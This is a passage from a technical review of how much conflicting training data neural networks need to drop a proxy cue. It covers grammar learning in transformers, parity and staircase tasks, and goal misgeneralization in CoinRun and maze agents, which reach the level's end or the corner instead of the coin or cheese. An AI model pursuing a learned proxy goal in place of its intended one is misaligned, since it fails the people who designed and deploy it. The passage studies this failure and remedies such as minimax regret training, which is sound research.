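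The transformers' behavior matched these totals. After training on 50,000 sentences made from the 120 types, they chose the hierarchically correct verb in nearly 100% of conflicting sentences. After training on the same number of sentences made from 12 types, they did so in about 50%, showing no preference for either rule. This would be expected if the one-state grammar is the best description, because that grammar does not encode agreement.

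The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the prediction matches the result on the second only if the one-state grammar is included. Comparing just the hierarchical and linear grammars would have predicted the wrong result, because the hierarchical grammar is shorter on the 12 types as well (203 to 220). The choice of prior seems less of a problem, since the hierarchical grammar beat the linear one on the 120 types in all 49 variations that Ahuja and colleagues tried. An automatic search for more compact grammars kept the same order but cut the gap from 229 to 67.

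A larger concern is that the calculation counts each sentence type once, however often it occurs in training. Ahuja and colleagues did this, following earlier work on children's language, so that the grammars would capture sentence structure and not word frequencies. But the linear grammar fits the 120 types slightly better than the hierarchical one, and counting repetitions would give that fit more weight. By the table's figures, the linear grammar would have a shorter total than the hierarchical one if each type counted more than about 11 times. At around 400 times, roughly how often each type occurred in the training data, the list of types would have a shorter total than either grammar. The match with the transformers therefore depends on how many times each type is counted.

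Ahuja and colleagues present the result as a correlation and do not argue that the networks contain these grammars. Qin and colleagues object that the account does not explain why networks usually learn the linear rule first, or why runs on the same data learn different rules. The calculation picks one best grammar for each dataset, so by itself it cannot predict what share of runs will follow it.

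## Boolean functions: cue complexity set in advance

Researchers can measure how hard a cue in English sentences is to learn, but they cannot easily set that difficulty. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial cues whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and recorded both whether a network adopted the target and how long it took. When few training examples conflicted with the cue, the networks often adopted the target late, so the number needed depends on how long training lasts.

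### Parity and staircase functions

Each input is a list of coordinates, each either +1 or −1. One group of coordinates determines the target cue, another determines the proxy cue, and the rest are irrelevant. Each cue is a *Boolean function*, a rule that turns its group into a single +1 or −1. A cue's *degree* is the number of coordinates in its group.

A *parity* function multiplies its coordinates together. A *staircase* function adds up products of increasing length and gives +1 if the sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise:

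$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

Here is an invented input with six coordinates, where both cues are parities:

| | Target (degree 3) | Proxy (degree 2) | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | −1, +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1 |
| Cue | (−1)(+1)(−1) = +1 | (+1)(−1) = −1 | |

The cues disagree, so this is a conflicting example, and its label is +1. If the target were a staircase, the sum would be −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the label would be −1.

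A higher degree makes parity much harder to learn because knowing only some of the coordinates doesn't help predict the label. In a parity of degree 3, x₁ agrees with the label on exactly half of all inputs, and so does x₁x₂. The network has to find the whole group, and 20 coordinates contain 4,845 groups of four and 184,756 groups of ten. Training time grows exponentially with the degree.

In a staircase of degree 3, x₁ alone agrees with the label on 75% of inputs. A network can learn x₁ first, then x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃. A higher degree adds steps, but training time grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases the better model of real data, where learning also tends to be gradual.

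### Setting the dose and measuring the delay

Qiu and colleagues call the probability that the two cues agree on a training example the *confounder strength*, λ. The dose is 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.9, 10% of the training examples conflict. At λ = 0.5, the proxy carries no information about the label.

In the parity tasks, half of the conflicting examples had only the proxy cue and half had only the target cue, so a network that output "yes" only when both cues were present would get half of them wrong.

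The network has two layers and 100 hidden units, and it is not pretrained. In the main experiments, each *epoch* (a round of training) uses 10,000 newly generated examples. In typical pairs, a parity of degree 4 is the proxy for a parity of degree 10, or a staircase of degree 7 is the proxy for one of degree 14.

The measure is the number of epochs until the network's outputs reach a correlation of 0.95 with the target on random inputs (97.5% accuracy). The cues disagree on half of these inputs, so a network that followed the proxy would have a correlation of 0, and one that reaches 0.95 must be correct on at least 95% of the conflicting inputs.

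### Small doses and simple proxies cause long delays

Simpler proxies generally delayed learning of the target more, and even a proxy almost as complex as the target caused a noticeable delay. The dose made little difference above about 20%, but below that, training time rose steeply. Even at a dose of 1%, the network eventually learned the target perfectly.

These results are averages, with 30 runs per setting in the main comparisons. For parities, individual runs varied widely when few training examples conflicted with the proxy and the proxy was fairly complex.

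The supply of new examples matters to this result because longer training raises the number of conflicting examples even when the dose stays the same. A 1% dose gives 100 conflicting examples in one epoch and 100,000 in a thousand epochs.

### Why the network learns the proxy first

Training changes each weight according to its *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Qiu and colleagues calculated the gradients for two parities at the start of training, when the network has not yet singled out any coordinates. For a suitable set of neurons, the gradient on each cue's coordinates differs from the gradient on irrelevant coordinates by

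$$\text{proxy gap} = \left(\lambda - \tfrac12\right)(\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}), \qquad \text{target gap} = \tfrac12\,(\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1})$$

where *s* is the proxy's degree and *c* is the target's. (Both formulas leave out an overall minus sign.) The larger the gap, the more easily training can pick out that cue.

The factor in front is half the cue's correlation with the label. The target's correlation is 1, so its factor is ½. The proxy's correlation is 2λ − 1, so its factor is 0.4 at a dose of 10% and zero at a dose of 50%.

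ξₖ measures how strongly a majority vote over all *n* coordinates correlates with the product of *k* of them. The majority vote appears because a neuron with equal weights is active when most coordinates are +1. The gradient for a coordinate's weight depends on the label multiplied by that coordinate. When the label is a parity of *s* coordinates, multiplying it by one of them leaves a product of the other *s* − 1, while multiplying it by an irrelevant coordinate gives a product of *s* + 1. The gap is the difference between the majority vote's correlations with these two products.

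The size of ξₖ falls roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so when *n* is large, two extra degrees shrink the gap by a factor of about *n*. The effect is weaker with few coordinates. For degrees 4 and 10 and a 10% dose, the exact values for 21 coordinates make the proxy's gap about 16 times the target's. (The formula requires an odd number, and the parity experiments used 20.)

This advantage shrinks as the dose rises and disappears only at about 48%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that training time may jump when the proxy's gradient overtakes the target's. For these degrees, that point is far from the 20% at which they saw the jump, so it probably isn't the main explanation for the jump.

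*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition, showing that the network learns the proxy faster at first if the proxy's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the target's strength. Here α corresponds to λ, and the condition again depends on how easy the proxy is to learn relative to the dose.

### Why the delay grows so steeply

A second result explains the jump better. Suppose part of the network has learned the proxy and the rest has learned nothing. At a dose of 10%, the network does best by giving the proxy's answer a probability of 0.9. Each training example then affects the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives the wrong label, which is 0.1 for an ambiguous example and 0.9 for a conflicting one.

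The ambiguous examples contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the conflicting ones 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, for a total of 0.18. If the proxy were unrelated to the label, the total would be 0.5. The gradient toward the target is therefore only 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 times as large as it would be without the correlation. In general, the factor is 4λ(1 − λ):

| Dose | Gradient toward the target | Training time, if inversely proportional |
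|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 250 |

The last column is a rough guide, because the slowdown eases as the network becomes more confident about the target, and the time to learn a parity need not be inversely proportional to the gradient. But the column has the reported shape. It changes little as the dose falls to about 20% and rises steeply below that, so a smooth curve can look like a threshold.

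The proxy's degree does not appear in this factor. According to Qiu and colleagues, a simpler proxy causes a longer delay because the network learns it sooner, so the gradient toward the target drops earlier.

### With limited data, the delay becomes an error

With a fixed training set, longer training may not help. In parity tasks with 20,000 or 40,000 examples, many runs ended in low correlation with the target, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Qiu and colleagues also tested two harder pairs of cues. In one, a staircase of degree 10 was the proxy for a staircase of degree 14, with 60,000 examples. In the other, each input joined two photographs. The target was whether one showed a cat or a dog, and the proxy was whether the other showed a truck or a car.

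| Task | Dose | Correlation with target at this dose | Correlation with target at a 50% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircases | 10% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Photographs | 5% | 0.375 | 0.70 |

Memorization is a likely reason. A network can follow the proxy on ambiguous examples and memorize the conflicting ones, after which learning the target would barely reduce the training loss. It cannot memorize them when every example is new. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons is critical for memorizing conflicting examples, and that disabling such neurons lowers accuracy much more on those examples than on ambiguous ones.

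Some methods try to raise the effective dose of conflicting examples without collecting new data. Just Train Twice, for example, briefly trains a first network, treats the examples it gets wrong as conflicting, and gives them more weight when training a second network. This requires a period when the first network has learned only the proxy. With parities there was such a period, and Qiu and colleagues could identify most of the conflicting examples. On the harder staircases and photographs, the network learned both cues at the same time. The overlap between the chosen examples and the truly conflicting ones (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was then below 0.5, and giving the chosen examples more weight did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

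Pretraining helped with photographs, as it did for RoBERTa on grammatical cues. In easier photograph tasks, the number of conflicting examples and the proxy's complexity affected pretrained networks much less than networks with random starting weights.

### The proxy remains after the target takes over

The two cues end up in largely separate groups of neurons. Neurons that respond to the proxy's coordinates early in training mostly keep doing so, and neurons that did not respond to the proxy early on later learn the target. In a small network, this may leave too few neurons to learn the target.

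To check whether the network still represented the proxy, Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer to predict it. When the dose was small, the retrained layer predicted the proxy well even long after the network had learned the target. At a dose of about 40%, its predictions of the proxy got worse as the network learned the target.

The loss function gives a reason for the proxy to persist. Suppose the network's output is γ_c times the target plus γ_s times the proxy, where larger numbers mean more confidence. Its loss is then

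$$L = -\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s), \qquad \phi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The first term is for ambiguous examples, where the cues reinforce each other, and the second is for conflicting ones, where they pull in opposite directions. Before the network has learned the target, the best γ_s is log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.2 at a dose of 10%. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls toward half that value, 1.1. (Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, but setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives half.)

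With γ_c = 5 and γ_s = 1.1, the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.8% on ambiguous examples and 98.0% on conflicting ones. It answers both kinds correctly, so it would meet any threshold based on accuracy, even though the proxy still affects every output.

Retraining only the last layer can reduce that influence further. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for target neurons and 0.97 for proxy neurons. After Qiu and colleagues retrained this layer on data with a 50% dose, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01. The hidden neurons for the proxy were unchanged, but they now had almost no effect on the network's output. A small amount of balanced data was enough to get most of the benefit. Once a network has learned both cues, it may therefore need far fewer conflicting examples to switch than it needed to learn the target.

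### A threshold dose requires a stated training budget

A published threshold dose depends on the rule used to stop training. If a network learns the target at a dose of 1% but takes much longer than at 10%, then 1% is above the threshold for a long training run and below it for a short one. By the rough estimates in the table, the threshold is near 10% with a budget of three times the training time needed without a proxy, and near 1% with a budget of 25 times. With unlimited new examples and time, there might be no threshold above zero.

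*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* supports this with a proof for a simple case, in which the target is a parity of degree 2 and the proxy is a single coordinate. If the dose shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of coordinates *d* grows, the network gets nearly all conflicting inputs wrong, even after training that would be enough to learn the target if there were no proxy.

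For a fixed dose δ, the paper estimates when the target overtakes the proxy in an idealized single neuron:

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\delta(1-\delta)\,\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

Here τ* is the number of training steps times the learning rate (the size of each step), and w₀ is the target's small starting weight. With w₀ = 0.001, reducing the dose from 10% to 1% makes the wait about 4.6 times as long, and a further reduction to 0.1% multiplies it by nearly seven. The wait is finite at every dose above zero. The formula is unreliable at large doses, since it gives a longer wait at 40% than at 10%, whereas in the paper's simulations higher doses favor the target more.

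The budget also has to include the number of distinct examples. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on a parity of 9 coordinates hidden among 18, with no proxy cue. After 10,000 steps, accuracy was 76% with 8,000 training examples but 50%, the same as guessing, with 80,000. After 100,000 steps, accuracy with the larger set reached 100%. An experimenter who added data without adding steps could therefore conclude that extra examples do harm.

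Transformers may also be an exception to the finding that networks eventually learn the target from unlimited new data. Paren combined one parity that always matched the label with five simple ones that each matched it 60% of the time. After 100,000 steps, ordinary multilayer networks did better when trained on new examples throughout than on a fixed set of 8,000, but transformers often did worse on new examples. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) links similar failures on noisy data to transformers' bias toward simple functions. Paren's transformers might have succeeded with more steps, so the result is about how quickly they learn, not what they could eventually learn.

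In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two parities at a fixed dose of 10% and found that higher learning rates made them follow the target more. The effect was large on images of handwritten digits, with color as the proxy and a dose of 2.5%. For one standard image network, accuracy on balanced test data ranged from 68% to 92% depending on the learning rate.

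Barsbey and colleagues propose that a high learning rate quickly makes the network very confident. While it still follows the proxy, it makes confident mistakes on conflicting examples, and these dominate the loss as if there were more of them. The resulting large updates can reset neurons that had relied on the proxy. In the digit task, neurons that favored the proxy early in training often stopped doing so at a high learning rate, so the persistence that Qiu and colleagues observed may depend partly on their low learning rate.

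## CoinRun and the cheese maze: moving the goal during training

Unlike a classifier's training examples, which either conflict with the proxy or don't, video game levels can conflict with it to different degrees, because a designer can move the goal by one square or to the far side of the level. The share of levels with a moved goal therefore doesn't fully measure how much conflicting training an agent gets. In experiments with two games, placing the goal anywhere in a few levels seems to have changed an agent's behavior more than moving it slightly in nearly all levels.

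### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a game from OpenAI, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent needs skills that work in layouts it has never seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the attempt, and nothing else earned any reward. They trained the agents for 200 million steps with PPO, the same method that Cruz and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

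Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened consistently across ten random seeds.

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be following at least two proxy goals, moving right or reaching the wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. PPO also trains a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic had learned a different proxy. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The same training levels produced two proxies in one network, and levels that separate the coin from these proxies may have to correct both.

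### Random coins in 2% of levels

To see how much variety would prevent this, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, lists the shares as 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the nonzero shares come to about 2,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 11,000 levels.

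Langosco and colleagues counted both *capability failures*, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and goal misgeneralization, in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization fell to roughly a third of its original rate, and larger shares reduced it further. They plot the rates but don't list the numbers. They also set no criterion for success, so the experiment has no threshold dose in the strict sense. They tested no share between 0 and 2%, so 1% or even 0.1% might have worked as well. Later experiments in grid worlds used smaller shares.

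The fall in goal misgeneralization somewhat overstates the improvement. The 2021 version measured both failures on levels with randomly placed coins, and capability failures became more common as goal misgeneralization declined, perhaps because going after a coin in an awkward place is riskier than running past it. The share of coins collected must therefore have risen by less than goal misgeneralization fell. The 2022 version measures capability failures on the training levels instead, so its two failure rates can't be combined in this way.

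An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Even with no randomly placed coins in training, goal misgeneralization was less frequent than it would be for such an agent, so the original agent may not have ignored the coin completely.

Accidental hits also mean that fewer than 2% of training levels distinguish going for the coin from running right. If a random coin lies on the agent's path, running right loses no reward, so the level doesn't separate the two goals. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained only on coins at the right-hand end collected 59% of randomly placed ones. If the same rate held here, at most 41% of the levels with random coins would separate the goals, or about 0.8% of all training levels.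 An agent that always ran right would then lose less than 1% of its possible reward in training, but even this small loss was enough to change what most agents did.

Although the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of attempts, that still amounts to at least 4,000 attempts. Each attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the 200 million training steps contained at least 200,000 attempts.

### Cheese near the corner of a maze

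In the second game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random in the test, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. As the region grew, the agents got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was "quite large". The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

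The "size" of the region is the length of its side, not the number of squares in it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a series of 15 networks and analyzes one of them. Network *n* was trained with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right *n* × *n* squares, and the largest mazes measured 25 by 25.

This lets us estimate the share of training levels that had the cheese away from the corner. If every square in the region were free, the share would be 1 − 1/*n*². If walls fill half the region, it is 1 − 2/*n*². The average distance in the last column is the number of squares across plus the number down, ignoring detours around walls.

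| Side of region | Cheese off the corner, no walls | Cheese off the corner, half walls | Average distance from corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 89% | 78% | 2 |
| 5 | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 9 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 14 |

The share passes 90% when the side reaches 5, although a region that size covers only 4% of the largest mazes. Between a side of 5 and a side of 15, the share hardly rises, but the average distance more than triples. Langosco and colleagues do not say which sizes count as "quite large", but a side of 5 probably does not. If so, moving the cheese a few squares in more than nine levels out of ten did less to remove the proxy than moving the coin anywhere in one level out of fifty.

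This comparison is only suggestive because the two games are different. Langosco and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would place the cheese anywhere in 2% of the mazes and in the corner in the rest.

### Why small moves can teach so little

The average penalty for following the proxy probably does not explain why the CoinRun and maze results differ, because it was small in both. PPO discounted rewards by 0.1% per step in these experiments, so ten wasted steps reduced the reward by about 1%. A maze agent that visits the corner first and then turns back to cheese a few squares away loses roughly that much. In CoinRun, with random coins in 2% of the levels, an agent that always ran right would have lost less than 1% of its reward on average.

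A better explanation may be that small moves leave room for a rule between the proxy and the target. Here are three rules that a mouse could follow:

| Rule | Cheese in the corner | Cheese a few squares away | Cheese across the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner and stay there | full reward | often none | usually none |
| Go to the corner, then to any cheese nearby | full reward | nearly full reward | usually none |
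| Go to the cheese | full reward | full reward | full reward |

When the cheese is always within a few squares of the corner, the middle rule does almost as well as the intended one. More levels of the same kind would not change this, because the two rules clearly differ only when the cheese is far from the corner. Number sequences without target-only examples also allowed a similar in-between rule. In CoinRun, a random coin can be anywhere in the level, so even 2,000 such levels include many that no rule about location can solve.

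Larger regions in the maze add cheese that is farther away, which gradually removes the middle rule's advantage. In the smaller mazes, a region with a side of 15 may cover the whole maze. The slow improvement in the maze could therefore come from an increase in strongly conflicting levels, even though the share of levels with any conflict barely changes.

In a third game by Langosco and colleagues, following the proxy also only delays the reward. The agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys had no use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because keys are a more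 frequent signal than rewards. They did not vary the ratio of keys to chests in training, so the experiment doesn't show how many conflicting examples it would take to move the agent off the proxy.

### Coins in the last fifth of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels with random coins. Their agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level also ran past coins in the middle. It earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it apparently collected coins only by accident. This is clearer evidence that the agent was indifferent to the coin than the baseline comparison by Langosco and colleagues.

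Shah and colleagues then spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, placing them 80, 90 or 100% of the way along. The coin was therefore away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels. After this training, agents collected coins placed anywhere, including near the start.

| Experiment | Share of training levels with goal moved | Farthest move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
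| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | up to 2% | anywhere the agent can reach | far less goal misgeneralization |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | about 67% | 20% of the level | agent collects coins anywhere |
| Maze with a region of side 5 | 92–96% | 4 squares across and 4 down, in a maze of up to 25 by 25 | agent probably still relies on the corner |

The last two rows are puzzling. In both, the goal moved by up to about a fifth of the level, and a rule tied to location would have worked in all the training levels. In CoinRun, that rule would be to run right and go after the coin only near the end. Shah and colleagues' agents learned something more general, but the maze agents apparently did not.

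The difference may come from what the agent sees. The CoinRun screen scrolls with the character, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin near the start. An agent that has learned to go after a coin on the screen can do so anywhere. The maze agent sees the whole maze in one image, and the cheese always appears in the same part of that image during training, so the agent may have learned to detect cheese only there. If so, the effect of moving the goal slightly depends on how similar it looks in other places.

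Shah and colleagues also trained their agents differently, using another reinforcement learning algorithm, V-MPO, and about 100 million levels instead of 100,000. Their agents had a memory, while those of Langosco and colleagues saw only the current image. Memory can matter when coins may be anywhere. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes it as necessary for good performance in a version of CoinRun with several scattered coins, where agents sometimes have to retrace their steps. No one has tested which of these differences produced the more general behavior.

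Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten seeds, with 1,000 test attempts for each. An average can hide a few runs that kept the proxy, as it did in question formation, but if the average is high, few runs can have kept it.

### Conflicting levels without rewards

In all these experiments, the agent received rewards on the distinguishing levels, so it could learn which goal was correct. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether an agent could use such levels without rewards. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. For comparison, they wrote a simple policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

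Their alternative is a proprietary algorithm called ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It begins with the same rewarded levels and then works in four steps:

1. The agent explores 50 levels with random coins, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward information.
2. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two hypotheses about what earns reward. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
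3. A person looks at a typical high-reward image for each hypothesis and picks the correct one.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that skips the human choice and pursues the average of the two hypotheses.

| Agent | Coins collected | Compared with the simple policy |
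|---|---|---|
| Simple policy | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | +3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | +9.92 points |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | +16.20 points |

The standard agent's 59% is only 3.5 points above the 55.5% for moving right at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped up and down against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

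The ACE agent still missed 28% of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues do not report the score of an agent trained with rewards for randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how much of this shortfall comes from the method and how much from the difficulty of the levels. Some of the ACE agent's advantage over the standard agent could come from practice, because it had 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins and the standard agent had none. A useful control would have been a standard agent that practiced on the same levels and was rewarded for reaching the right-hand end. The percentages are also not comparable with the failure rates in Langosco and colleagues' graph, because the two studies used different baselines.

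The 50 levels are far fewer than the 2,000 in the smallest nonzero dose of Langosco and colleagues, but they also supplied less information. An ordinary conflicting example shows both that the two cues can disagree and which one determines the label. The 50 levels showed only that the cues can disagree. A human then gave a single yes-or-no answer that settled which cue to follow, and the agent learned to act on it over a further 100,000 steps.

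Unrewarded levels alone cannot show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color over shape. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects, and the training levels are consistent with both.

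## Grid worlds: doses from one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese a short way in most levels of their maze, but they never tried placing it anywhere in the maze in just a few levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in a similar maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, and ran matching experiments in two other games. Levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy cue made up between 0.001% and 10% of training levels. Under ordinary training, it took about 10% to move the agent off the proxy in two of the three games. Under a method that seeks out levels where the agent does badly, 0.001% was enough.

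### Three games with a mouse

In each game, a mouse moves one square at a time through a 13-by-13 maze. A program generates the mazes, giving each square a 25% chance of being a wall. An attempt lasts at most 128 steps, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ambiguous level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese on a random free square |
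| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately at random |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Following the proxy reduces the reward by different amounts in the three games. Reaching the dish ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no reward. In the corner game, the attempt continues after the mouse reaches the corner, and a detour of 40 extra steps reduces the reward by only about 4%, as in the original maze. A low score in that game therefore means that the mouse often failed to reach the cheese at all.

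Keys and chests is the least clear-cut game. The mouse needs one key per chest, and picking up several keys on the way can be fastest, so the best route depends on the layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify these levels only by the number of keys and chests.

The labels are approximate in the other games too. In the corner game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing. Every policy scores zero on those levels and the agent cannot learn anything from them, so a stated dose of 1% is effectively about 0.93%.

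### When following the proxy is good enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about when training can produce an agent that follows the proxy. The first concerns the usual objective in reinforcement learning, a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so suppose it finds some policy π whose average return *V* is within a tolerance ε of the best:

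$$V(\pi;\text{train}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{train}) - \varepsilon$$

Returns lie between 0 and 1, and α is the dose of distinguishing levels. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy with an average loss within the tolerance ε pursues the proxy in every level. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ambiguous levels, by definition, and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is at most ε.

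Suppose the dose is 1%, the tolerance is 2%, the best policy earns 0.95 in every level, and a mouse that goes to the corner earns nothing if the cheese is elsewhere.

| Policy | Ambiguous levels (99%) | Distinguishing levels (1%) | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9500 |
| Go to the corner | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9405 |

The corner policy falls short by 0.0095, less than half the tolerance of 0.02, so training could stop at either policy. The corner policy will average only 0.095 in later use if 90% of the levels are distinguishing.

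The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient for this but not necessary. In the example, the corner policy stays within the tolerance until the dose exceeds 2.1%. If following the proxy lost half as much reward in each distinguishing level, the policy would stay within the tolerance up to 4.2%. Ruling out a proxy therefore takes more distinguishing levels when following it loses less reward.

Theorem 1 shows only what is possible. An agent that always goes to the cheese also meets its condition, as does one that goes to the cheese in 98% of levels and stands still in the rest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model a network's preference for goals that are simpler or quicker to learn. They also do not measure ε, so the theorem cannot be used to predict the dose at which a real agent will switch. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise shows only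 that goal misgeneralization can result when training environments are fully ambiguous between two goals, the equivalent of a zero dose.

### Training on the worst levels

The second theorem replaces the average return with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level θ and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In *regret-based training*, a second algorithm, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Ideally, this produces a *minimax regret* policy, whose regret on its worst mixture of levels is as low as possible.

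In the example, the corner policy has a regret of 0 on ambiguous levels and 0.95 on distinguishing ones. An adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, however rare they are in the original mixture, so the average regret would be 0.95, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

According to Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, including the one it encounters after training. The agent sees the whole level, so one policy can in principle act optimally in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level. This bound does not depend on the dose α.

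Nobody needs to know in advance what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing. The theorem has other requirements, though:

- The adversary must be able to find or create distinguishing levels.
- The reward must be correct in those levels, which may be hard to ensure in rare situations that the designer did not foresee.
- The adversary must find the worst levels. If its choice falls short of the maximum regret by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.
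- The agent must see everything that matters about the level.

If the agent cannot see everything, some regret may be unavoidable, for example when two levels look identical but call for opposite moves. The adversary may then keep choosing levels like these and neglect others where the agent could still improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning stalls in this way and proposed an algorithm that keeps improving the agent past that point. The problem does not arise in the three mouse games, where the agent sees the whole maze.

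Choosing levels with a low return instead of a high regret did not work when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner game. At most of the doses, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of newly generated ambiguous levels. The agents trained this way did badly even on ambiguous levels. Choosing by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of zero.

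### Thresholds with a fixed mixture

The standard method, *domain randomization*, trains the agent on levels drawn from a fixed mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO, running 256 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps per round. If each copy gets one new level per round, 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels. The last column of the table uses that total to convert doses into numbers of levels.

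| Game | Training steps | Seeds | Approximate threshold dose | Distinguishing levels at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 200 million | 8 | 10% | 156,000 |
| Cheese on a dish | 200 million | 3 | 1% | 16,000 |
| Keys and chests | 400 million | 5 | 10% | 312,000 |

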